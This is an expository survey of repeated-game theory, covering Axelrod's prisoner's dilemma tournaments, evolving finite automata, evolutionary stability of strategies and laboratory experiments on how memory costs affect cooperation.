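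Psomas and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders normally do best to bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose the auctioneer publishes the encrypted bids in scrambled order and opens only the second-highest, to prove the price, and that one bidder would earn a large reward for finding out who values the item most. He could bid high enough to outbid everyone, so that the opened bid belongs to that rival, and then try to unscramble the order. His chance of success is negligible, but if the reward is large enough, he gains on average by overbidding. Honest bidding is then not a Nash equilibrium, but it is still a pseudo-Nash equilibrium.

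They also modify Halpern and Teague's secret-sharing procedure for three players so that everyone gives up after about n attempts, and they let the value of the secret grow like 2ⁿ. A player can now gain by cheating in the last attempt. The chance of getting that far shrinks like (26/27)ⁿ, but the secret's value grows faster, so the expected gain is far from negligible. The procedure is still an equilibrium by the sampling definition. When n is 1,000, the chance that the players still lack the secret after 1,000 attempts is about four in 10¹⁷, so nobody would see the benefit of cheating at the end.

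With fixed payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, sharing remains an equilibrium despite a deadline, even under the older definition that ignores negligible gains. If β is 0.4 and the two companies stop after 100 rounds, they reach the last round about once in 10²² exchanges, so planning to cheat there gains practically nothing. But a company that did reach round 100 would gain 2 points on average by withholding its share. Kol and Naor required that players still want to continue after any number of rounds, and neither definition guarantees this. Both consider only the gains expected before play begins, so they do not fully answer the argument from backward induction.

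The replacement theorem also excludes protocols whose security depends on how people behave. Psomas and colleagues distinguish assumptions about the state of the world, such as the difficulty of a mathematical problem or the security of a chip, from assumptions about behaviour, such as an honest majority. Theorists use equilibrium to predict whether players will follow the rules, so they can't assume that most players will.

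Their example is a blockchain, a shared public record that stays reliable as long as honest participants control most of the computing power behind it. A miner gets a large reward for finishing a task quickly and a small one for finishing it slowly, but working quickly costs him more than the extra reward. In the ideal game, where the record's timestamps are perfectly reliable, he would work slowly and accept the small reward. On some real blockchains, miners can manipulate the timestamps, so he could work slowly and still claim the large reward. The ideal game then gives the wrong prediction, and an economist has to analyse the miners' incentives within the protocol.

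## Computer tournaments and evolving automata

The proofs so far concern players who have already found the best machine. In a tournament or an evolutionary simulation, nobody has to find it. Machines play one another, and those with high scores win prizes or leave more copies. Researchers can then see which of the many equilibria a population reaches, although this depends on which machines take part and how new ones arise.

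### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs were the ones used here, except that a lone defector got 5. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, came first among 14 programs. It won again in a second tournament with 63 entries, in which entrants did not know how long the games would last. Tit for tat can never outscore the opponent it is playing. It won because it got nearly 3 per round against most of the field, while less cooperative programs did badly against one another.

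In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament 25,000 times using the surviving code of the 63 entries. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the reruns, with an average score of 2.88. A program by Otto Borufsen won another 31 per cent, so Axelrod's tournament might have had a different winner with other random numbers. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat, but it can end a run of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent looks random or hostile.

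Tit for tat also owed its success to the other entries, many of which resembled it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 later strategies, most of the top places went to computer-trained strategies, including a 16-state automaton in sixth. Borufsen's program did best of the original entries, finishing 16th.

Errors change the ranking as well. When Knight and colleagues gave each action in the original field a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, the cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit for tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Axelrod had earlier tested a 1 per cent chance of misreading the opponent's action, and tit for tat still won. The two tests used different kinds of error, so their results do not strictly contradict each other.

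*Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Romero, 2011) shows why errors hurt tit for tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players mistakes cooperation for defection, they take turns defecting until another mistake occurs, which is as likely to make them both defect as to restore cooperation. However rare the mistakes are, all four outcomes are equally common in the long run, so each player averages 2 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

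Another two-state machine, win-stay, lose-shift, recovers quickly from errors. It starts with C, repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated, and switches if he defected. After one misreading, two such machines play (D, C), then (D, D), and then cooperate again. If each player misreads one action in a hundred, they average about 2.94 per round. Romero proved that in a class of prisoner's dilemmas with two-state automata, this is essentially the only equilibrium that leads to cooperation. How well the machine deters defection depends on the payoffs. A constant defector alternates between 4 and 1 against it, for an average of 2.5, but if the 4 were 5, as in Axelrod's tournaments, he would average 3, as much as a cooperator.

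### Which machines take over

Axelrod also let his 63 programs reproduce according to their scores, and tit for tat became the most common. In his review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore argues that this proves little. In a replication by Bruce Linster, tit for tat made up only slightly more than a sixth of the final population. Linster then varied the programs' initial shares, and tit for tat was the most common survivor in only about a quarter of cases. When he started instead with all 26 automata that have at most two states, grim usually ended up with more than half the population.

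In 1978 Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz studied a different restriction, in which players remember only the opponent's last action. These players have just eight strategies, and only tit for tat remains after repeatedly removing strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Grim is not among the eight because it needs a longer memory. In *A Bounded Rationality, Evolutionary Model for Behavior in Two Person Reciprocity Games*, Prisbrey (1993) complains that researchers often choose the competing strategies arbitrarily, for example by including tit for tat and leaving out grim without giving a reason.

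One way to avoid choosing the machines by hand is to use a genetic algorithm, which represents each machine as a string of symbols. It copies the strings of machines with high scores, splices parts of different strings together and makes occasional random changes. Axelrod ran 40 such simulations of 50 generations each. In 11 of them, machines that open with a defection were doing well at the end. He expected these machines to die out once they had eliminated the naive cooperators they exploited. But according to Binmore, the early success of machines like tit for tat was temporary in Daniel Probst's much longer simulations, and the machines that opened with a defection won in the long run.

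The simplest of these is tat for tit, the same automaton as Rubinstein's machine with a Showoff state and a Cooperative state. It is also win-stay, lose-shift with D as its first action. Two copies defect once and then cooperate forever. The opening defection barely lowers their payoffs in a long game, and it lets them exploit any opponent that always cooperates.

Miller, in *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a genetic algorithm to compare automata that receive accurate reports of the opponent's actions with automata that sometimes receive false ones. The strategies that evolved in the two conditions differed significantly. Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, allowed mistakes in carrying out actions and in perceiving them. As mistakes became more likely, the automata became simpler, cooperated less and tolerated fewer defections.

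In Knight and colleagues' noisy tournament, by contrast, some of the more elaborate programs did better. Their opponents were fixed, so a program that could restore cooperation after an error had plenty of cooperative partners. Ioannou's automata evolved alongside their opponents, which may have come to exploit forgiveness.

Ho (1996), in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, simulated games of known length, starting with a population that often defected. Without penalties, the automata evolved to cooperate. Penalizing an automaton's size destroyed this cooperation, but penalizing each switch between states did not.

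The proofs about charges for memory suggest why. Under a charge for size, a cooperator does better by dropping the punishment state that he never uses. Under a charge for switching, he can keep that state without being charged unless he carries out the threat, since two machines that cooperate steadily never leave their C states. Whether charges for complexity undermine cooperation therefore depends on whether players are charged for having an ability or only for using it.

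### When mutants meet one another

Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, approached the problem with proofs instead of simulations. They asked which machines can resist a small group of mutants when payoffs are long-run averages and smaller size only breaks ties. Write P(a, b) for the average payoff of machine a against machine b. A population of a's is stable by their test if, for every mutant b, one of the following holds:

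1. P(a, a) > P(b, a), so the mutant does worse against the existing population.
2. P(a, a) = P(b, a) and P(a, b) > P(b, b), so the mutant does equally well there but worse against other mutants.
3. The payoffs are equal in both comparisons, and b has at least as many states as a.

Always defecting fails this test. A grim mutant loses the first round to a constant defector and then defects forever, so it averages 1, the same as the defectors. Two grim mutants average 3 against each other, while a defector averages only 1 against grim, so the mutants do better overall. Their extra state doesn't count against them, because size matters only if all the payoffs are equal.

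Grim fails too, because an unconditional cooperator gets the same payoffs with only one state. Tat for tit passes, because a machine can average 3 against it only by defecting at least once and later settling into cooperation, which takes at least two states.

More generally, Binmore and Samuelson proved that only outcomes with the highest total payoff are stable, even in populations that contain several kinds of machine. Any less efficient population can be invaded by mutants that recognise one another by unusual opening moves and then cooperate.

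In Rubinstein's model nobody benefits from such a signal, because only one player at a time considers changing his machine. A player who faces a constant defector gains nothing by switching to grim, and the extra state counts against him, so permanent defection remains an equilibrium. Rubinstein also let players replace their machines during play, which eliminates tat for tit, whereas Binmore and Samuelson's machines keep their states for the whole game.

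Volij (2001, *In defense of DEFECT*) objects to the order in which payoffs and size are counted in their test. If smaller size breaks the tie in each match, grim mutants do worse than defectors in nearly all their matches, and always defecting is the only stable strategy. Volij obtained the same result from a learning process in which players observe a sample of last period's machines and choose the best reply to it. Everyone eventually defects in this process, whatever the cap on the number of states.

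To see how the two tests differ, suppose a small fixed charge lowers a player's payoff by 0.001 per round for each state. Grim mutants in a population of defectors lose 0.001 more per round than the defectors but gain 2 whenever they meet one another, so they spread if they make up more than one player in 2,000 and die out if they make up less. Volij's test considers groups so small that the charge always outweighs the gain, while Binmore and Samuelson's test treats the charge as smaller than any possible gain. In a population of 1,000, two mutants would be enough to spread, so Volij's result seems a poor guide to finite populations in which the charge for memory is very small.

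Cooper's *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity* (1996) also uses a fixed charge, but its weaker standard of stability allows a mutant to do as well as the existing population, though not better. Under this standard, almost any average payoff between those of permanent defection and full cooperation is stable if the charge is small enough. Volij attributes the difference from Binmore and Samuelson's result to the definition of stability rather than to the size of the charge.

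### Every equilibrium has a way out

A population that resists each kind of mutant on its own may not resist two kinds in succession. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do as well as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they exceed two thirds of the population, a defector averages more than 3 in a long game and can take over, although it would have failed against tit for tat alone.

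A population of defectors can also move away from defection. A machine that opens with D and then copies its opponent behaves just like a constant defector as long as everyone defects. If such machines happen to spread to more than a third of the population, a machine that always cooperates averages more than 1 and begins to spread.

In *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), García and van Veelen proved that no strategy, however sophisticated, is safe from invasion by a sequence of mutants if the game is likely enough to continue after each round. In *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018), they argue that simulations agree with this once researchers analyse the transitions between strategies properly, and that how new strategies arise affects cooperation more than the players' cognitive abilities do. A study that reports a single winner may have stopped too early or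 left out the mutants that would have defeated that strategy.

Penalizing automata for each state they use changes the theory more than it changes the simulations. In *In and out of Equilibrium II*, van Veelen and García (2012) proved that, with such a penalty, always defecting resists all sufficiently small invasions, while a sequence of mutants can still displace every other equilibrium. Yet when they simulated evolution with low penalties, the population kept moving among strategies with different levels of cooperation. The penalty puts the first mutants in a sequence at only a slight disadvantage, which chance can easily overcome in a finite population.

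### Does a longer memory help?

William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012 that a player gains nothing from a longer memory against a fixed opponent who reacts only to the last round. Suppose player 2 uses tit for tat and player 1 repeats C, C, C, D. The outcomes repeat in the order (C, D), (C, C), (C, C), (D, C), and player 1 averages 2.5. To follow this pattern, he needs to remember more than one round, because after (C, C) he sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects.

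He could instead toss a coin after every (C, C) and cooperate after the other outcomes. The order of play would change, but each outcome would occur as often as before, so both players' averages would stay the same. The general proof does this for every possible last outcome. It replaces the longer strategy with one that cooperates with the same average frequency after that outcome, and player 2 responds in the same way because he never looks further back. (The long-run frequencies must not depend on how play begins.)

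But the right replacement depends on the opponent. Against a constant defector, player 1 would have to cooperate two times out of three after (C, D) to reproduce the same sequence's results. So a player who meets many different opponents, or must first find out which one he faces, may benefit from remembering more. The theorem is therefore compatible with the large advantage that extra memory can give in matching pennies, where the player with more states uses them to discover his opponent's cycle.

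Press and Dyson also found strategies that look back only one round and can force a fixed relationship between the two players' payoffs. For example, a player can ensure that his gain over the payoff from permanent mutual defection is twice his opponent's. García and van Veelen note that such extortion can help cooperation get started but is never a stable end point of evolution. In a tournament that Knight and colleagues ran with strategies from this family, some did well, including a generous variant that came first, but others finished far down the ranking.

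Most simulations have covered only a few well-known strategies or those that use only the previous round, as *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) points out. A strategy that uses the last n rounds must specify a probability of cooperating after each of 4ⁿ possible histories: 4 probabilities for one round, 16 for two and 64 for three.

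Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, compared memories of one and two rounds in 289 different games. In each generation, players either adopted a new random strategy or compared their payoff with another player's and tended to copy the more successful one. Slight noise meant that no player cooperated or defected with certainty. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1 per cent, populations with one-round memory reached the highest possible average payoff in every prisoner's dilemma, but not in most games like chicken. In many of those games, players do best by taking turns. Populations with one-round memory often settled instead on one player repeatedly giving way to the other, and players who took turns could not displace them. Populations with two-round memory reached the highest payoff in all 289 games, averaged over ten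 runs of each.

These populations are not permanently stable either, but defection can be rare in them. Nowak examined a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up 95 per cent of what his partner gains. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating when the mutation rate was below 0.01 per cent. It cooperated nearly all the time at rates between 0.5 and 5 per cent, and did neither consistently at higher rates. Cooperation usually ends when players drift towards unconditional cooperation, as in the example with tit for tat. Frequent mutation slows this drift in a large population by maintaining a variety of reciprocating strategies, but it shortens cooperative periods in a population of 100.

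Nowak's mutation rule also favours extreme strategies, because in most of the simulations each new probability has a two-thirds chance of being as close to 0 or 1 as the noise allows. When Nowak allowed only these extremes, populations with a memory of one round had 16 possible strategies and never reached the highest payoff in a prisoner's dilemma. Populations with a memory of two rounds had 65,536 and reached it in every game.

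## Laboratory experiments with people

Experiments can measure how much of a burden memory is for people and test whether that burden changes how they play. In simulations of evolving automata, researchers choose the penalty for each state of memory.

### What people would pay to avoid a rule

In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) had 275 people, mostly undergraduates, carry out 14 rules written as automata. For each rule, a person typed 20 letters, and after each one the computer showed one of two letters at random. One rule, which is tit for tat with letters in place of actions, was to type x until the computer showed b, then type y until it showed a, and then start over.

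Each participant then named the lowest payment they would accept to follow each rule instead of doing the trivial task of typing the same letter 20 times, which paid $2. The computer drew a payment between $2 and $6 and assigned the rule only if the payment was at least as high as the participant's stated minimum, so people did best to answer honestly. The cost of the rule to that person is their stated minimum less $2. People earned about $20 on average for a session of up to two hours.

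| Rule | States | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 2 | $0.69 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | $1.00 |
| Switch after three defections, start over after one cooperation | 4 | $1.23 |
| A four-state rule that counting does not simplify | 4 | $1.73 |
| Tit for tat, described with two redundant states | 4 | $1.79 |

On average, an extra state added $0.24 to the cost, and an extra transition added half as much. These results support Rubinstein's assumption that people dislike states and Banks and Sundaram's assumption that they dislike monitoring. Fear of mistakes does not explain the results, since the median person made one mistake in 14 rules and the estimates were almost the same for people who made very few mistakes.

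The number of states is still a poor measure of what people find complex. Theorists measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest automaton that plays it, but people wanted $0.79 more to follow tit for tat when its description contained redundant states. They did not notice, or did not use, the shorter version. But they found a rule much easier if they could follow it by counting. They wanted $0.50 less for the rule that waits for three defections than for another rule with four states, about the same reduction as for removing two states.

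That second finding poses a problem for Neyman's explanation of cooperation. A tit-for-tat machine needs 98 extra states to defect first in round 100, because it can only count rounds by moving through states. At $0.24 each, those states would cost more than $23, but a person only has to keep one number in mind.

Oprea also had some people work out in their heads what the rule would require at the end, without typing the earlier letters. This raised the average cost by $0.30, more than an extra state did. Finding the best machine involves this kind of reasoning, yet nearly all the models assume that players do it without effort. After people had carried out one of the hardest rules ten times, its cost fell by about $0.48, but only about half of that reduction remained when the letters changed. A fixed charge per state therefore describes beginners better than it describes people with long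 experience of one game.

The experiment does not measure the burden of keeping an unused state, on which Rubinstein's argument depends. Because the letters were random, people regularly used the states they were paid to remember, whereas Rubinstein's players drop a punishment state because they never use it. Random letters also make grim look easy because they soon send a grim player to his final state, where he can stop paying attention. Against a steady cooperator, he would have to keep watching for a defection in every round.

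Jones (2014), in *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, tested whether complexity affects play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. He made cooperative strategies more complex by making the cooperative move, or the defecting move, change with the state of the game. People then cooperated less and used a simple selfish strategy more often. Ho's simulations had shown the same shift when larger automata were penalized. Jones's result does not contradict Neyman or Halpern and Pass, because in their games defecting profitably takes more memory than cooperating. The drop in cooperation may reflect a dislike of complexity, but someone who found the new rules easy might also defect because he expected his partner to get confused.

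### The strategies that people use

Experimenters cannot run an infinitely repeated game, so they end it at random. After each round the game continues with probability δ, so a person who wants to maximize expected earnings should play as if δ were their discount factor.

Researchers can see only people's choices, so they usually have to estimate their strategies. They list candidate strategies, assume that each person follows one of them with occasional errors, and calculate what share of people following each strategy would make the observed choices most likely. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, checked this method by asking people to specify a reply to each possible outcome of the previous round. The computer then played these strategies for them, with δ between 0.5 and 0.95. Most of the strategies were always defecting, tit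 for tat or grim, and the usual estimates recovered them fairly well. Oprea reports that an earlier literature survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette found that the same three strategies accounted for more than 70 per cent of play in most treatments.

By Oprea's estimates, these strategies are among the easiest to carry out, and people do seem to weigh a strategy's effort against its benefit. They give up constant defection more often when cooperation earns more or δ is higher. When the computer sometimes reverses their actions, so that simple strategies set off needless rounds of punishment, a majority use something more complex than tit for tat. By contrast, Ioannou's automata became simpler as errors became more common.

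The popularity of grim and tit for tat counts against Rubinstein's model in its strict form, in which neither can survive. It also counts against the equilibria in which players first display their threats, since neither strategy opens with a defection. People may not notice an unused state, or may keep it because they can never be sure the other player will cooperate. Many people also think it fair to repay others in kind, which would make tit for tat attractive however many states it has.

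Estimates of people's strategies based on their choices alone can depend heavily on which candidate strategies are considered. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber estimated that 55 per cent of people in one treatment of an earlier experiment played tit for tat, while Yves Breitmoser estimated that 90 per cent of people in the same treatment played a strategy called semi-grim. A semi-grim player chooses at random in every round, with a chance of cooperating that depends on the previous round. The chance is high after mutual cooperation, low after mutual defection, and in between if only one player defected, whichever player it was. In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024) reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of people. One type nearly always defects, and the other two play semi-grim but differ in how often they cooperate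 in the first round.

Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, addressed the dispute over whether people randomize by letting them state probabilities. A majority randomized, but they did so less as they gained experience, and moved towards tit for tat, grim and always defecting. Both sides therefore seem partly right, and semi-grim seems to describe beginners better. This matters for the theory because Neyman's equilibrium between two tit-for-tat machines fails if machines can randomize during play.

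In an earlier experiment, reported in *Constructing strategies in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Romero and Rosokha (2018) let people build strategies of almost any length. Each strategy was a set of rules of the form "if the last rounds went like this, do that", and the longest rule that fitted the history decided the next move. People in six sessions each played 60 games with δ at 0.95, for an expected length of 20 rounds per game. They first chose their own moves, then built rules they could still override, and finally had to let their rules play alone.

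Most of the strategies behaved much like always defecting, tit for tat or grim, but many had an extra rule to defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation. These rules rarely took effect, so the usual estimates could miss them, but they contributed to the decline in cooperation during a game. They are hard to reconcile with a strong dislike of using memory, because these people used extra memory to defect.

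The extra rule made some sense. Each player got 32 when both cooperated, while a lone defector got 50 and his opponent got 12. Against tit for tat, a player who defected once and then returned to cooperation gained 18 in one round and lost 20 in the next, or 19 after discounting, for a net loss of about 1. Against an opponent who overlooked a single defection, he would gain 18. Against grim, however, a single defection would end cooperation for good. Some people may also have believed that a long game was due to end soon, although the chance of another round was always the same.

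People's beliefs about others matter too, especially for Eliaz's model, in which players prefer simple forecasts. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people built automata to explain records of play, and correctly identified unconditional strategies, punishment strategies and strategies that count. When several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to infer a punishment strategy, and their wrong answers were usually more complex than necessary. This counts against Spiegler's related model, in which players reject an unused threat in favour of a simpler explanation, because people seem ready to believe in threats they have never seen carried out.

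### Games with a known last round

Experiments gave contradictory answers about whether people learn to defect earlier in games of known length. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that defection began earlier as people gained experience, but James Andreoni and John Miller found in 1993 that it began later. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 people and ran a new one with more than 200 students.

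Each student in the new experiment played 20 or 30 games, each with a new randomly chosen partner. Games lasted four or eight rounds. Players got 51 points each if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 63 points and the cooperator 22 in the easy version, while in the hard version the defector got 87 and the cooperator 5. Students earned between $12 and $35. The table shows the rate of cooperation in the first 15 games and in the later ones.

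| Game | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

At first many students switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With experience most of them settled on a threshold strategy, which cooperates as long as the other player does, up to some chosen round, and defects from then on. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57 per cent in the first game to 89 per cent in the last. This shift made early rounds more cooperative. But the thresholds also moved earlier, as backward induction would suggest, with the most common round for cooperation to break down coming about one round earlier for every ten games played.

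An experiment's length can therefore affect its conclusion. In the easy eight-round game, students cooperated in 48 per cent of rounds in their first game, 61 per cent in their eighth and 52 per cent in their thirtieth. A researcher who stopped after eight games would have concluded that experience makes people more cooperative.

Embrey and colleagues explain first-round cooperation by how optimistic a player has to be about his opponent cooperating. Suppose each player can choose only grim or always defect. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 used elsewhere, grim is better in a game of H rounds if the player thinks the chance that his opponent plays grim is above 1/(2H − 2), which is 1/6 for four rounds and 1/14 for eight. A longer game therefore favours cooperation even among people who can reason backwards through any number of rounds, because the gains from cooperation may last longer while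 the risk is still confined to the first round.

They chose payoffs that made this critical probability the same, about 0.41, in the hard eight-round game and the easy four-round game. If people cooperated in long games because backward induction was too hard for them, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. The difference in first-round cooperation was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that cooperation depends mainly on the number of steps, though a modest effect is still possible given the gap of 57 to 45 per cent in later games.

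These results do not look like Neyman's equilibria. Threshold strategies account for most of the play, so little of it could have involved anything like his passwords, and people had no trouble keeping track of eight rounds. Nearly all the students learned to defect against a cooperator in the last round of the easy game, which gained them 12 points, worth about four or five cents. If tracking each further round had cost them $0.24, as an extra state did in Oprea's experiment, the cost would have exceeded the gain. Games this short cannot refute Neyman's theorem, which concerns games that are long compared with the players' memory.

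Play moved in the direction backward induction predicts, but not as far. In the later games of the easy eight-round version, students still cooperated in 88 per cent of first rounds. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated a thousand games. In the simulations, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent for a very long time in the easy eight-round version, but it soon fell below 10 per cent in the other three.

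In *Resilient Cooperators Stabilize Long-run Cooperation In The Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Defection began earlier each day for several days, but this shift stopped after about a week. About 40 per cent of the players were "resilient cooperators", who did not start defecting earlier even when continuing to cooperate cost them money.

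The explanation Kreps and others gave in 1982 fits the resilient cooperators better than any limit on memory does. If enough opponents will cooperate for as long as their partners do, a selfish player also does best to cooperate until near the end. Some of the resilient cooperators may care about their partners, and others may hope to maintain cooperation in a group they will meet again the next day.

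Concern for others explains less of how the students in Embrey and colleagues' experiment behaved. Someone who cooperates out of kindness has as much reason to do so in the last round as in the first, but last-round cooperation fell to 3 or 4 per cent. Even the most cooperative student defected at least 34 times. Reuben and Suetens, in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, tested the motive directly by comparing how the same person behaved with and without further rounds to come, while controlling for what that person expected of their partner. According to Embrey and colleagues' summary, people cooperated mainly for strategic reasons.

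In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected the other player to do. These expectations were generally accurate, and players expected play to develop differently in games of known length than in games without a fixed end. Failure to anticipate the end therefore does not explain why people cooperate in games of known length.

### Adding to the load on memory, and reducing it

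Halpern and Pass proposed testing their account of tit for tat by showing players a count of the rounds. Embrey and colleagues unintentionally came close to running this test, because their students could look at the complete history of play at any time. The students defected at the end, as the account predicts when counting takes no effort. But they also cooperated in the early rounds, and the effort of counting cannot explain this if counting took almost none. The experiment had no matching group without access to the history, so it cannot show what difference access made.

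In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2023) compared people's choices in a one-person task with and without help tracking past events. People chose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they had to discover, and the best procedure required them to keep track of several states. Without help, most used simpler procedures with fewer states and often earned less as a result. When the computer tracked and organized past events for them, they switched to the most complex procedure, which was also the best one. Concern for others cannot explain the switch, because nobody else was involved. The experiment is good evidence that the burden of tracking states changes behaviour, but it does not show that the same burden sustains cooperation.

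The computer's help in organizing events may have been essential. People in Oprea's rule experiment found the rules about equally hard to follow whether they could see only the latest letter or all the earlier ones too. A list of past moves may therefore help less than a counter, at least in games longer than eight rounds.

In 1998 Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind tested how an added memory load affects play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Students played either without interruption or with a turn at the card-matching game Memory after every round. Without interruptions, most students' choices resembled win-stay, lose-shift, and the rest resembled a generous tit for tat that forgives some defections. The interruptions increased the share of students who played like generous tit for tat. Students who kept to win-stay, lose-shift did better in the prisoner's dilemma but worse at Memory.

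The number of states cannot explain this shift, because tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift both have two. Halpern and Pass's way of counting fits better, because it treats tit for tat as needing no memory and win-stay, lose-shift as needing to remember the player's own last action. But the evidence is indirect, because Milinski and Wedekind inferred the strategies from choices, and an interruption may also distract people or make them care less about the game.

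A memory load can also slow the move towards defection. In a four-player prisoner's dilemma of known length, people had to memorize a number in each round. Those with a short number moved towards constant defection faster than those with a long one. The direction of this effect agrees with Neyman and with Halpern and Pass, who expect limited memory to protect cooperation. The result is equally consistent with slower learning under load, in which case the protection would be temporary.

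Tennis players have far more practice at randomizing, and more at stake, than students in a laboratory. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders analysed serves in ten important men's matches. In equilibrium a server wins equally often whether he serves to the receiver's left or right, since otherwise he should serve more to the better side. The players came close to this, unlike most people in earlier laboratory games, but they switched sides more often than chance would produce. Gauriot and colleagues later confirmed this excess switching with a much larger sample.

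The excess switching is consistent with both Halpern and Pass's explanation and muscle memory. The equal winning rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because the rates would also be equal if the receiver ignored the pattern or if the pattern were too slight to be worth exploiting. Ten matches are also too few to detect a small difference between the two sides.
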